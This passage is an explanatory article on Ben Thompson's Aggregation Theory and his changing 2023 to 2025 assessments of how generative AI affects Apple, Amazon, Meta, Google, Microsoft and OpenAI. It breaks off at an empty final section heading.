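# Ben Thompson's Aggregation Theory applied to generative AI and the big tech companies

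## What Aggregation Theory says, 2015 to 2022

Aggregation Theory is Ben Thompson's account of why a few internet companies, especially Google and Facebook, have so much power over the businesses that supply them. Thompson writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the business and strategy of technology. He writes in *About* that he started the newsletter in 2013 and went full-time in 2014, after jobs at Microsoft and Automattic and an internship at Apple, and that he owns no individual shares in companies he covers. Since 2022 he has used the theory, together with ideas from the business scholar Clayton Christensen and the programmer Joel Spolsky, to judge which big technology companies gain from generative AI, the models that produce text, images and other content on request.

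### The 2015 theory

Thompson named the theory in 2015, when he noticed that three of his recent articles, on Airbnb, Netflix and slow web pages, shared an argument. Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory* starts from the value chain, the sequence of businesses that bring a product to its user. In a consumer market, the chain has three parts: suppliers, distributors and users. A company can make outsize profits by monopolising one part or by integrating two into a single business that rivals with only one part cannot match.

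Before the internet, integration depended on controlling distribution. Book publishers combined distribution with control of authors, taxi firms combined dispatch with cars and medallions (the licences to run a cab), and hotels combined a trusted brand with rooms. All of them controlled supply and waited for users to come to them. Thompson argues that because users have always far outnumbered suppliers, a distributor that pays for every transaction gets more leverage from controlling suppliers than from dealing with users.

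The internet lowered both costs. Sending a digital good to one more person became almost free, so a delivery network stopped being much of an advantage. Software took over sign-up and payment, so a distributor could afford to deal with every user directly. According to the theory, distributors can then no longer win by locking up suppliers, so they compete on the experience they offer users. The best experience draws the most users, and suppliers follow on whatever terms the distributor sets. Their arrival improves the experience, which draws more users. The suppliers end up close to commodities, meaning that buyers treat them as interchangeable. Because one such distributor can serve everyone and gets better as it grows, Thompson expects winner-take-all markets.

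His evidence was a list of seven companies: Google, Facebook, Amazon, Netflix, Snapchat, Uber and Airbnb. The essay doesn't list firms that had the same traits and failed, so the theory is better read as a pattern in successful cases than as a tested law. In Stratechery's *The Problem with “Aggregation Theory”, Demand at Scale, Supplier Power and Value*, Thompson answers a critic, Taylor, who saw little new in the theory and held that supply and demand had always mattered equally. Thompson thought that Taylor agreed with him in substance, and returned to a case from Stratechery's first month, in which Verizon gave in to Apple over the iPhone in 2010 because its customers were leaving for AT&T. The case is good evidence that whoever controls demand can dictate terms to suppliers. It also supports Taylor a little, since a phone is a physical product and Apple's power over Verizon didn't depend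 on free distribution.

### A newspaper and Google

Thompson's standard example is newspapers, which he recalls delivering by bicycle in Stratechery's *The AI Unbundling*. A local paper owned presses and a delivery network, and it was the main source of printed news for readers in its area. It hired journalists to fill the pages and sold the space beside their articles. Advertisers had few alternatives because radio and television had limited channels and airtime. The paper's readers were also the advertisers' potential customers, so each copy brought them both news and ads. For each extra reader, the paper had to pay to print and deliver another copy.

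Stratechery's *Popping the Publishing Bubble* explains that the internet let every publication reach every reader. Advertising space became effectively unlimited, and the price of an ordinary ad fell towards zero. Advertisers had always been interested in readers mainly as potential customers, and they could now use ad networks to identify and track likely customers across many sites. Publishers had far more traffic than before but few ways to profit from it.

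Google built its position by breaking publications into single pages, which searchers can reach without seeing the rest of the publication, and by combining search results with data about the searcher. That data made its advertising effective. Google employs no reporters to write the pages in its results. Publishers let it list their pages because search brings them readers, and many pay specialists to help them rank higher. A publisher that withdraws loses a main route to its readers, while Google loses only a few of its many results. This imbalance is what Thompson means by power over suppliers.

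### The 2017 definition and the levels

Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Books and Blogs* (2017) that he had come to see his first essay as incomplete. His stricter version, Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators*, sets three conditions. A company that fails to meet any of them is not an Aggregator, though it may still be hugely profitable.

An Aggregator must have a direct relationship with its users, through payment, an account or habit, as with people who search on Google without logging in. It must also serve them at zero marginal cost, meaning that an additional user or request adds no cost. Thompson divides marginal cost into the costs of making the good, delivering it and handling the transaction. The last condition is a network with several sides, in which demand attracts supply and each new customer costs less to win than the one before. For most companies, each new customer costs more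 to win, because the product suits the first customers best and later ones take more persuading. An Aggregator avoids this because new suppliers keep improving the offer. Thompson concludes that a business that creates its customer value in-house, as a company selling the output of its own AI model does, generally does not qualify, because rising acquisition costs will eventually limit its growth.

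Thompson acknowledges in footnotes that "zero" marginal cost is an approximation. Data centres and bandwidth cost enormous sums in total, and in the very long run all fixed costs are marginal. He claims that an Aggregator has so many users that the cost of serving each one is tiny relative to revenue. Apple's hardware business does not meet this criterion, because every iPhone costs money to build, and neither does Amazon's own retailing. Apple's App Store does, and so, to a degree, does Amazon's marketplace for outside merchants, who bear the marginal costs themselves.

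Thompson ranks aggregators by how they get their supply. Netflix, at Level 1, has to buy its shows. Its large audience gives it buying power, but Level 1 aggregators take longer to build and are vulnerable to rivals with more money. Uber, at Level 2, owns no cars, but it must check drivers' backgrounds and verify their vehicles, which slows the growth of supply. Google is the model for Level 3 because it gets its supply of websites at no cost and without having to recruit them. Social networks are also at Level 3 because their users write the posts.

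Thompson puts Google and Facebook in a separate class, super-aggregators, which serve advertisers as well as users and suppliers and have no transaction costs with any of them. He introduced the term in 2017 in Stratechery's *The Super-Aggregators and the Russians*, after Senator Mark Warner criticised Facebook for accepting roubles for political ads. Warner had made his fortune in mobile phone licences, and Thompson compares Facebook to a phone network, which also has high fixed costs, low marginal costs, direct customers and a service that gains value with each subscriber. But a phone network needs a conversation, a credit check and a SIM card for every new subscriber, while Facebook only adds a row to a database for each new user or advertiser. Advertisers buy through a self-service page in any of 55 currencies. Thompson contrasts this with Twitter and Snapchat, which sold most of their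 advertising through sales staff, so their costs rose with their revenue. Snapchat had been on his 2015 list of examples.

### Christensen and Spolsky

Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, wanted to know why well-run companies lost their lead. His first evidence came from disk drives, and *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reviews it. Established makers tended to lead when a new drive held more data, which existing customers wanted, but newcomers led when it was instead smaller, lighter and more rugged, and the established makers then languished or failed.

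Sustaining innovation is Christensen's term for technology that improves established products in ways existing customers already value. Disruptive innovation starts out worse by mainstream standards, appeals to other customers because it is cheaper or more convenient, and then improves until mainstream customers switch to it. An established company can lose its market by sensibly declining to invest in the new product, since its best customers have no use for it, the margins are lower and the market is small. Some incumbents have avoided this by giving the new business to a separate unit, as one newspaper did to keep its lead in the move to digital.

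Thompson accepts this reasoning for the world in which Christensen developed it. In Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption*, also from 2015, he argues that it depends on a cost the internet removed. Managers used to focus on the most profitable customers because each additional customer brought a marginal cost or an opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative the company gives up). If both are zero, one company can serve the top and bottom of the market together, and users will choose the better product over one that is merely good enough. It then makes sense to start with customers who will pay a lot and cut prices as the fixed costs spread over more people.

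Uber, the case in dispute, opened with black cars priced well above taxis and took three years to introduce UberX, which could compete with taxis on price. Christensen concluded that Uber was not disruptive. Thompson agreed, but saw this as a limit of disruption theory, since taxi medallions were plummeting in value anyway. Uber is an awkward example of zero marginal cost, though, because someone has to drive each passenger, even if Uber doesn't bear that cost.

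Thompson uses two tests of whether a new technology threatens an incumbent, and they can produce different results. An incumbent is safe under Christensen's test if the technology suits its customers and margins, and under Thompson's own if the incumbent holds the users and can keep serving more of them at no additional cost.

In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), Spolsky explains why large companies were paying programmers to write open source software, which anyone may use for free. A product's complement is another product whose falling price raises demand for the first, as cheaper flights to Miami raise demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore wants its products' complements to cost as little as possible, and the lowest price it can hope for is the one that sellers of indistinguishable goods charge. Spolsky concludes, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products'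 complements." According to *Laws of Tech*, he probably drew on *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

The personal computer gives two examples of the rule. IBM documented its PC's interfaces so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards, which helped it sell more PCs. Microsoft deliberately licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively, then sold it to the hundreds of firms that cloned the machine. PCs became a commodity, and nearly every one needed Microsoft's software. Spolsky cautions that some products are harder to commoditize than others. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked immediately, but people resist changing their office software even when the alternative is free.

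### Where the profit goes

Thompson drew on another of Christensen's ideas, the law of conservation of attractive profits, in Stratechery's *Netflix and the Conservation of Attractive Profits*, shortly before he named Aggregation Theory. The maker of an integrated product designs its parts to work together. The parts of a modular product meet at standard interfaces, so many firms can supply them and they become cheap and interchangeable. Christensen's law holds that when modularity removes the profit from one stage of the value chain, the chance to earn it with a proprietary product usually appears at an adjacent stage, where performance is still not good enough.

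Profit goes to companies that integrate parts others must buy separately. In the PC, the processor was the part that needed improving, so Intel kept its design proprietary and earned good profits while the rest of the computer became modular. In the BlackBerry, an early handheld email device, the whole product needed improving, so its maker integrated it, and the processor had to become modular to fit in.

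Thompson applied this to services. A hotel integrates vacant rooms with a brand that travellers trust. Airbnb's reputation system provides trust without a hotel brand, so hosts can offer any spare room, and Airbnb integrates that trust with booking. Netflix dropped the broadcast schedule and integrated buying shows with its subscriber relationships. An Aggregator is thus a special case of Christensen's law, in which integration is on the user's side and supply is modular.

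Thompson qualified the claim in two ways. First, he argued that aggregation leaves makers of highly distinctive television with bargaining power that Airbnb hosts and Uber drivers lack. Second, he disagreed with Christensen about Apple. Christensen expected modular rivals to erode the integrated iPhone's position, but Thompson argued that consumers notice and will pay for the quality that integration brings, even though business buyers and analysts cannot measure it.

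### The 2022 essays on generated images

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. A week later, Stratechery's *DALL-E, the Metaverse, and Zero Marginal Content* compared what games and social networks pay for content. Games need expensive art, and the expense grows with realism, which is one reason even the largest game worlds have limits. Social networks get their content free from users, mostly in simpler forms. TikTok extended this model by picking videos for each viewer from the whole service, rather than relying on the viewer's friends as Facebook had. Thompson saw image and text models as the next step, generating new content from existing content at what he took to be zero marginal cost. He expected video to follow within several years, and thought virtual worlds would make economic sense only with content this cheap.

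Later that year, in *The AI Unbundling*, he placed the models in a longer history of how ideas reach an audience. He described five stages: creation, substantiation (putting the idea into words or pictures), duplication, distribution and consumption. Writing let people take in an idea without hearing its author speak. The printing press removed the labour of copying, so distribution became the bottleneck, and newspapers made money from it. The internet then removed that bottleneck too. Creation and substantiation were still tied together, since a person with an idea for a picture had to be able to draw it, but image models were beginning to separate them. Thompson illustrated the essay with Midjourney, another image model, and the results were rough. When he asked for light flooding through a door, he got a flood of water, and his newspaper boy was missing several limbs. The pictures still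 conveyed his point, and he paid nothing for each one beyond a $600 annual plan.

Thompson inferred from the newspaper precedent that creators with nothing distinctive to offer would have to compete for attention against people producing at no marginal cost, and that Aggregators would direct that attention. He expected distinctive creators to become more valuable. This part of the argument favours Google and Facebook, because users depend more on whoever sorts content as the amount of it grows.

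Thompson had assumed, like many others, that AI would concentrate power in companies able to collect and clean vast amounts of data. He concluded that this assumption "may be mistaken" because developers were now training large models on barely filtered text and images from the open internet, and Stable Diffusion, an open source image model released in the summer of 2022, could run on a personal computer. Abundant content could still strengthen the companies that control access to the audience, even as the tools to produce it become available to everyone.

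Both essays rely on analogy, and neither includes an estimate of what it costs to run a model. Sending another copy of an article uses almost no resources, but generating each new picture requires more computing. By January 2023, Thompson himself was warning in Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five* that making something with AI has marginal costs.

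## The January 2023 essay on Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft

Thompson began 2023 by asking what generative AI would do to the Big Five: Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, a few weeks earlier, and he wrote in Stratechery that AI was clearly "a new epoch in technology". He said he was using Christensen's framework, so he asked whether AI would sustain or disrupt each company's business. In his June 2025 Stratechery article *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, he used Apple and Google to explain the test. AI sustains Apple's business if it makes Apple's devices better, and disrupts Google's if it works better than search but earns less.

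Thompson's reasons draw on Aggregation Theory. Apple and Meta already have the users and the distribution, so they can put other people's inventions to use. Google's difficulty comes from what its users do on the results page. Marginal cost is relevant to Amazon, which sells the computing that AI products use.

### Four earlier eras

Thompson found that four earlier eras didn't quite fit a simple rule for classifying innovations in hindsight. Under that rule, an innovation was sustaining if established companies came out stronger and disruptive if startups took most of the value.

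The personal computer disrupted nearly every established computer maker. It was less powerful and less profitable than the larger machines they sold, so IBM was happy to buy the chip from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Those two suppliers came to dominate a market far larger than the old one. The internet mostly created new markets, which new companies such as Google and Facebook filled. The incumbents they hurt were mostly outside technology, such as media companies.

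Cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet, was also very disruptive. Cheap standard servers replaced specialised hardware, and startups selling software by subscription took over features of older companies' products. But most of the core infrastructure came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which had all succeeded in earlier eras. Apple and Google, also existing companies, came to dominate mobile. Apple stopped treating the phone as a small PC, and Google used Android to protect its advertising business instead of selling the operating system for a profit.

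Thompson concluded that disruptive innovations come from new entrants to a market, but that the entrant can be a large company expanding from another business. Whether an incumbent copes depends on its business model. Microsoft struggled with mobile, but online software strengthened it because it had already moved its customers to subscriptions.

This amendment makes the theory fit the history better but also makes it less useful for prediction. If a big company can be the disruptor, the theory doesn't predict how AI will affect big technology companies as a group. Thompson had to consider separately whether AI suited the way each company already made money.

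### Apple

Apple had long used machine learning to recognise photos and voices and make recommendations, but Thompson thought none of this had made a major difference to its business. He saw an opportunity for Apple in Stable Diffusion, an open source image model developed outside the company. Within weeks of its release, developers had reduced its hardware requirements enough for it to run on an iPhone.

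In December 2022 Apple released a version of the model tuned to its own chips, and changed its operating systems to match. It could alter the model because the code was open, and it could tune its operating systems to its chips because it designs both. Apple pointed out that users' data would stay on their devices and that developers would spend less on servers.

Thompson expected Apple to design future chips with Stable Diffusion in mind, and thought it could build the model into its operating systems for any app to use. A small developer could then offer "good enough" pictures without the servers behind Lensa, a hit app that turned photos into avatars. Much as in the App Store era, the winners would be Apple, which would get better apps for its devices, and small developers, who would get tools and a route to customers. The losers would be DALL-E, Midjourney and the cloud companies that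 ran such services. He didn't expect them to lose everything, since he preferred DALL-E's and Midjourney's pictures to Stable Diffusion's and many people don't own Apple devices.

This is Spolsky's argument about cheap complements, except that someone other than Apple had paid to make the complement cheap. It also restores the economics of aggregation, because the phone's owner has already paid for the chip and another picture costs Apple and the app's developer nothing.

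The case for Apple is much weaker for text. In The Ringer's *How AI Could Change Apple and Google, Writing and Music, and Everything*, a January 2023 interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, Ben Thompson said that language models were too demanding to run well on a personal machine. He believed that a single ChatGPT question ran across 16 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while an image needed only one. Image generation might therefore become a commodity, but text was "still fairly centralized". His case for Apple therefore didn't cover ChatGPT, which he called the biggest release of 2022 and which had done most to make AI popular.

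### Amazon and the cost of each answer

Amazon's main interest in generative AI was AWS, its cloud business, which rents out GPUs. Thompson was less sure how generated text and images would help Amazon's own shoppers.

Some AWS customers rent GPUs to train models. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, the startup behind Stable Diffusion, said that training the model took 256 Nvidia A100 chips and 150,000 hours, at a market price of about $600,000. Thompson thought this "surprisingly low". The hours are a total for all the chips, so training would have taken about 24 days with every chip running, and the price works out to about $4 per chip per hour. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the same number of chips and hours, and names AWS as the cloud provider.

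The price of training Stable Diffusion is less certain than the number of chip-hours. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, cites Mostaque's figure of around $300,000 and reports that the startup Mosaic trained a comparable model for $160,000 a few months later, and then for under $50,000. More recently, *Stretching Each Dollar Diffusion Training from Scratch on a Micro Budget* describes training an image model for $1,890. Even at the highest of these prices, many companies could afford to train such a model, as The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* concludes. Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had needed about a million chip-hours, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion, but at the same hourly price that would still cost only about $4 million.

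Thompson expected inference (running a trained model to produce an answer, image or action) to be a larger business for AWS than training. Amazon had to guess future demand when it bought GPUs. If it bought too few, it would turn away customers, and if it bought too many, some would sit idle while the company was trying to cut costs. Demand would depend on how useful the new products were and how much inference moved to Apple's devices. Amazon already designed some of its own chips and could make cheaper ones for models like Stable Diffusion, but it was also a major partner of Nvidia, which Thompson saw as a hedge.

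Thompson thought buying too many GPUs might not be the worst mistake for Amazon. If it had to sell the spare capacity cheaply, more developers could afford to experiment. Startups usually find a successful product by trying many versions on real users, but AI output has a marginal cost, so every trial adds to the bill. Thompson didn't think it was an accident that ChatGPT, the biggest hit at the time, was free to use and came from a company with its own model and a very favourable deal for Microsoft's computing power. He also expected costs to fall as models and chips became more efficient and cloud companies kept their machines busier.

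An AI company with marginal costs could still become an Aggregator if cheaper computing or more revenue per user made those costs negligible. In January 2023 OpenAI already had a direct relationship with ChatGPT's users, but each question from a free user added to its costs and brought in no money.

### Meta

Thompson had already made most of his case for Meta in Stratechery's *Meta Myths* (November 2022), when the company was worth 42% less than at one point in 2018. Investors were worried about TikTok and Apple's App Tracking Transparency privacy policy. Meta used to collect data inside advertisers' apps and websites, so it could tell with high certainty which ads had led to which sales. Apple's policy stopped Meta from matching ads to sales this way, and Meta estimated the lost revenue at $10 billion a year.

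Thompson argued that AI was the answer to both problems. Meta could use models to estimate who was likely to buy and which ads had worked when it could no longer see sales. It could also use AI to recommend videos from the entire network, as TikTok did, which was much harder than choosing from friends' posts. Both tasks required large numbers of GPUs, and a single A100 cost more than $10,000. Meta planned to spend $34 billion to $39 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2023, and its finance chief, Dave Wehner, attributed nearly all of the increase in spending to AI.

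Thompson expected the investment to pay off, partly because AI data centres should cost less to maintain and upgrade than to build. More importantly, he thought only Google could match it. Snap and Twitter couldn't afford to. He therefore expected Apple's policy, which had hurt Meta more than anyone, to eventually widen Meta's lead over smaller rivals.

This argument draws more on Aggregation Theory than on Christensen. A model that improves ads or recommendations is largely a fixed cost, and Meta had 2.93 billion daily users to spread it over. Its entire planned capital budget for 2023 came to about $12 or $13 per daily user, and a smaller network would have to pay far more per user for the same equipment. But Thompson added in January that Meta would need a lot of capacity to keep tuning its models to individual users, and would have to find a cheap way to do it. He thought Meta was probably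 developing its own AI chips.

Most of this concerns AI that predicts what people will click on or buy, which Meta was already using. Thompson was more tentative about generative AI. He expected Meta to offer advertisers tools that write and illustrate many versions of an ad and test them against each other. Meta's ads mostly introduce people to products they haven't heard of, and the vast majority don't lead to a sale, so advertisers can tolerate many failed experiments. Generating an ad has a marginal cost, but it is much lower than the cost of paying a person to make one.

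In the longer run, Thompson thought Meta might generate personalised content as well as recommend it, an idea that Sam Lessin, a former Facebook executive, had also proposed. The economics are less clearly favourable than in advertising, because Meta's users already write posts for free. Generated posts would have to hold people's attention better than users' posts to be worth their cost.

### Google

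Thompson worried most about Google, which he compared to Kodak. Kodak's share price peaked in 1997, the year Christensen published *The Innovator's Dilemma*. The company dominated film and had invented the digital camera. But its high margins came from film, which digital cameras don't use, so its managers had every incentive to believe that digital photography would only ever suit amateurs, and only after a long wait. Digital cameras did take more than 25 years after their invention to outsell film cameras. Kodak paid billions of dollars in dividends in the meantime and went bankrupt in 2012.

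Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind the latest AI models, which now threatened the company. Google claimed to have a better image generator than anyone else and was rumoured to have a far better chatbot than ChatGPT, but it had released neither.

Thompson thought the obstacle was how Google makes money from search. Advertisers bid in an auction for space beside the results. Older forms of advertising charged each time an ad appeared, and advertisers struggled to judge what each appearance was worth. Google charges only when someone clicks, so the searcher chooses the winner among the advertisers, just as they choose the best of the ordinary links.

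An assistant that gives one right answer leaves the user no results or ads to choose from. Thompson first made this argument in 2016, in Stratechery's *Google and the Limits of Strategy*, after Google introduced its voice-controlled Assistant. For years Google's home page had offered an "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which skipped the list of results and opened the top page. The button showed how good the search engine was, but it made no money because the user had no chance to click on an ad. Thompson asked "where do the ads go?" because the Assistant had the same problem.

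Google could take a commission on purchases instead, but Thompson expected that to bring in less. An advertiser will bid more for a click than its profit on one sale because the customer may come back. If the assistant completes the purchase, the advertiser may never build a relationship with the customer.

Thompson also wrote in 2016 that in a world of assistants a company must "own the interaction point". He thought Google was trying to do this by making the Assistant exclusive to its new $649 Pixel phone. By 2023 he accepted that he was wrong to expect the Assistant to stay exclusive, but he stood by his argument about advertising.

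Thompson's two tests give the most conflicting results for Google. Aggregation Theory suggests that Google was safe, because it had the users and publishers depended on it, but Christensen's test suggests that it was in danger, because a product that was better for searchers could be worse for advertisers. Thompson gave more weight to the danger. He acknowledged that the most lucrative searches, such as those for travel and insurance, might not suit a chatbot, but he thought this should only increase the concern. Google's managers could correctly tell themselves that search was better, as Kodak's had about film, while chatbots improved and search became more cluttered. He noted that Google's main business innovation in the previous seven years had been to fit more ads onto the page.

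A chatbot that gives direct answers can still make money from ads, however. OpenAI later put ads in ChatGPT, and within about 200 days they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*.

Thompson was careful not to say that Google had peaked, because he had said so before and, he wrote, been "hilariously wrong". He was probably referring to Stratechery's *Peak Google*, from October 2014, which makes a different argument. He considered Google's search business quite safe then, but expected television's brand advertising to move to social feeds, where Google was weak, leaving search a small part of a much larger market. The failure of that forecast is a reason to doubt his timing, but it is little evidence of whether direct answers can support advertising.

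Thompson attributed most such errors to timing. He still thought that "the outline of Search's peak seems clear", even if search remained profitable for years. This prediction is difficult to test, because a few good years at Google would be consistent with the comparison to Kodak, which prospered for decades after inventing the digital camera.

### Microsoft

Thompson wrote that Microsoft seemed "the best placed of all". Like Amazon, it rented out GPUs, and it was also the only cloud provider for OpenAI, which he considered the most likely newcomer to join the top technology companies. Supplying OpenAI was extremely expensive, but it meant Microsoft was building the infrastructure for the AI era.

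Microsoft also had little to lose in search. Thompson compared its search engine, Bing, to the Mac just before the iPhone, because both had some revenue but a small market share. If chatbot answers hurt Bing's advertising but won it many more users, Microsoft would benefit overall. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the same point in February 2023, when the company added a chatbot to Bing. "All I need is a few more users", he said, whereas his competitor had to keep all of its users and gross margin. His remarks appear in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*.

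After a report in *The Information*, Thompson also expected Microsoft to add OpenAI's models to its office software. Microsoft could charge extra for them within its existing subscriptions, without changing its business model. The difficulty would be making the new features helpful, like GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's tool for writing code, and not annoying, like Clippy, the animated paperclip in older versions of Office.

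The weak point in this verdict was Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI, which it didn't control. Thompson raised this in the February interview, when he asked Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, whether Microsoft now depended completely on OpenAI for what was arguably its most important technology. Scott replied that Microsoft still did a great deal of its own research, but had stopped some projects to avoid spreading scarce people and computers too thinly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the companies' dependence on each other "a little bit scary" and said that no contract could protect against it. Aggregation Theory suggests a further reason for caution, since OpenAI dealt directly with ChatGPT's users while Microsoft supplied the computing power.

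### Where the profit might go

Thompson ended with several possible outcomes and didn't say how likely each was. In one, OpenAI might become the platform on which every other AI company builds and capture most of the value. He thought this could also be good for Google, which he saw as best placed to become the second such platform, much as Microsoft is the main alternative to Amazon in cloud computing.

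Alternatively, open models might spread from images to text and make AI a commodity. Thompson thought this would probably have the greatest effect on the world but the smallest on the profits of individual companies. He suspected that the best opportunities would then be in industries where accuracy is essential. Established companies there would underinvest in AI because it made mistakes, forgetting, as Kodak had, that technology improves.

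Thompson suggested that the biggest winners might be Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. Nvidia had the best AI chips and also CUDA, the software developers use to program them. Nvidia's success was encouraging rivals to design their own chips, such as Google's TPU, but he expected everyone to keep using TSMC's factories for the foreseeable future. This fits Christensen's law of conservation of attractive profits, with chips as the adjacent stage.

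The verdicts on Apple and Microsoft depend on different outcomes. Apple gains most if good models are open and small enough to run on a phone, while Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth most if the best models remain scarce and need a data centre. Both verdicts could be right if the first outcome held for images and the second for text, as Thompson's remarks in the Ringer interview imply. If open models caught up in text as well, Microsoft could still sell cloud computing and office software, but its special access to OpenAI would be worth much less. TSMC is the safest choice on the list because it would make the chips in either case.

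Thompson suspected that AI's largest effect would be something nobody was yet considering. His example was Riffusion, which made music by using Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of sound. He also cautioned that even in technology a new epoch takes "a decade or longer" to transform everything around it.

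## How the verdicts on the five companies changed, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023 Thompson discussed OpenAI mostly as Microsoft's partner. By March he saw it as a consumer company, and from then on he had to decide how far AI would favour newcomers over companies that already had users, data centres and profits. His answer changed several times and came to differ by market. He thought a newcomer had won in consumer products, but in cloud computing he expected newcomers to bring the incumbents more business.

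### OpenAI as an accidental consumer company

OpenAI's most obvious business had been its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models for a usage-based fee. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users within weeks. In Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*, from March 2023, Thompson argued that market demand had led a group of researchers to aspire to be a consumer company. He compared ChatGPT to early Google, which was also so much better than its rivals that its origins didn't matter.

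Thompson called ChatGPT an Aggregator because of its new plugins, which connected it to other companies' services. There were 11, including Expedia, OpenTable and Instacart, and a user could load three at a time. He imagined OpenAI auctioning the default place in each category, so that travel sites, for example, would bid to be the one ChatGPT used. Suppliers would then pay for access to OpenAI's users, much as advertisers pay Google.

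This is looser than his 2017 definition, since ChatGPT still had marginal costs. Those costs were the basis of Thompson's next argument, that OpenAI had little commercial reason to keep its API because outside developers were using up GPUs that ChatGPT needed. He doubted that OpenAI would close it, but he advised startups to consider Microsoft's Azure cloud as a safer supplier. His view of the API looks worse in hindsight, since Anthropic went on to build a large business selling API access to developers.

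Thompson also warned that Bing might not gain as much market share as Microsoft hoped, because ChatGPT already had the public's attention and, he thought, was nicer to use. Only two months earlier, his case for Microsoft had included Bing's chance to win users from Google.

### Integrated and modular AI, May 2024

A year later, Thompson asked whether a company benefits from making every part of its AI products itself. Christensen had argued that such integration wins while a product still falls short of what customers need.

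In Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization*, Thompson placed Google at the integrated end of the spectrum and Amazon at the modular end. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on its own TPU chips in its own cloud, and builds its own apps on top of them. Gemini could take in two million tokens (fragments of words) at once, which Thompson thought had almost certainly required the chip and model teams to work together. Amazon's Bedrock service offers a choice of models, and the company acted as if every part of the AI value chain would become a commodity.

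Microsoft was in between, though not entirely by choice. It had organised its systems around OpenAI's models until OpenAI nearly collapsed in November 2023. Microsoft then began making the models behind its products easier to replace. Meta built only for its own apps, so it spent more on training Llama 3 to make inference cheaper.

Thompson doubted that Google's integrated approach would win. Integration was still an advantage in devices, but Google mostly sells internet services, which both it and Meta had built on commodity hardware. Many businesses already stored their data in a cloud other than Google's and would find it easier to use AI there. He expected models to become commodities because they would differ too little from one another. Most of the value would then go to platforms where the model is like the processor in a PC, a part that improves without developers having to know how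 it works.

This view favoured incumbents with broad reach and treated companies that only make models as replaceable suppliers. Thompson allowed one exception, which was that if models became capable enough to disrupt all of computing, every gain in performance would matter and integration would be an advantage. He was sceptical, and wrote that it was "up to Google to prove me wrong". He was also wary of how well the theory that models are commodities suited Amazon and Apple, and couldn't tell whether their belief in it was foresight or "motivated reasoning".

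### The June 2025 re-evaluation

Trouble at Meta prompted Thompson to revisit his 2023 verdicts. Meta's Llama 4 model had disappointed, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, was personally recruiting AI researchers with offers of up to hundreds of millions of dollars. In Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, Thompson assessed each company under nine headings.

Thompson rated Google's infrastructure (chips, networks and data centres) the best of the five companies, and its model good. He listed no partner, meaning an outside company that supplies a firm's main models. He also rated Google's data the best, because it has YouTube's videos and no website can realistically block the program that indexes pages for its search engine. For distribution, the ways a company can get AI to users, he listed Android devices, Search and Google's cloud.

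Under "core business", Thompson wrote that chatbots were disruptive to Google Search. Under "scarcity risk", meaning what AI might leave a company short of, he listed feedback data, presumably because people who ask a chatbot no longer show Google which results they prefer. He therefore classed AI as disruptive for Google, and named cloud computing as its potential new business.

Thompson didn't weight the headings or explain how they combine. Google ranked first on both infrastructure and data but still received the only unqualified "disruptive" rating, so its verdict depended almost entirely on how it makes money, as it had in 2023.

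Thompson's opinion of Google's performance had risen all the same. Gemini had improved rapidly and had the most attractive prices of any leading model. Google had also added AI-written summaries to its search results and, so far, kept its advertising income per search steady.

Apple had done worse than Thompson expected. He called Apple Intelligence, the AI features it announced in 2024, a debacle. Its core business was still safe because people used ChatGPT on their iPhones, but he compared this to Microsoft's position in the early internet era, when people went online with Windows PCs but the internet created the conditions for mobile, which surpassed the PC. He advised Apple to make the best hardware for using ChatGPT, including devices beyond the phone. If Apple insisted on independence, he thought it should buy a model company such as France's Mistral and spend billions more.

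Thompson still thought AI would sustain Meta's business, but he now saw the company as more exposed than he had realised. Meta sells people's attention to advertisers, and time spent with a chatbot is time away from its feeds. He also took Zuckerberg's apparent desperation as a sign of threats that his own earlier analysis had missed. This evidence is indirect, since an executive can overreact, but the point about attention doesn't depend on it.

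Microsoft had become less secure. Bing had gained little if any ground. Startups such as Cursor had overtaken GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft published no usage figures for its other Copilot products. Microsoft also charges for office software per employee, so AI that replaces office workers could reduce its sales. Most seriously, OpenAI was threatening to complain to antitrust authorities unless Microsoft gave up its rights to OpenAI's future profits. Thompson believed that Microsoft had most of the leverage, but only until the companies' agreement expired in 2030.

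Thompson's opinion of Amazon improved the most. AWS charges for use, so it could earn more if AI startups displaced companies that charge for software per employee. He wrote that AI was "not disruptive for any of Amazon's businesses", but in his headings he listed a possible threat to Amazon's online store from AI that recommends products sold elsewhere.

Thompson contrasted OpenAI's partnerships with Anthropic's. He thought ChatGPT had "won the consumer AI space", so OpenAI would clash with any company that wanted the same customers, including Microsoft and Apple. Anthropic had missed the consumer market and sold mainly to developers, so it could work closely with AWS, and even build for Amazon's Trainium chips, without competing for the same customer relationship. Anthropic's weakness was that developers could easily switch to a better model.

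In the terms of Aggregation Theory, Thompson's most successful newcomer had won in the way Google and Facebook had, by attracting users directly.

### Do past winners have an advantage?

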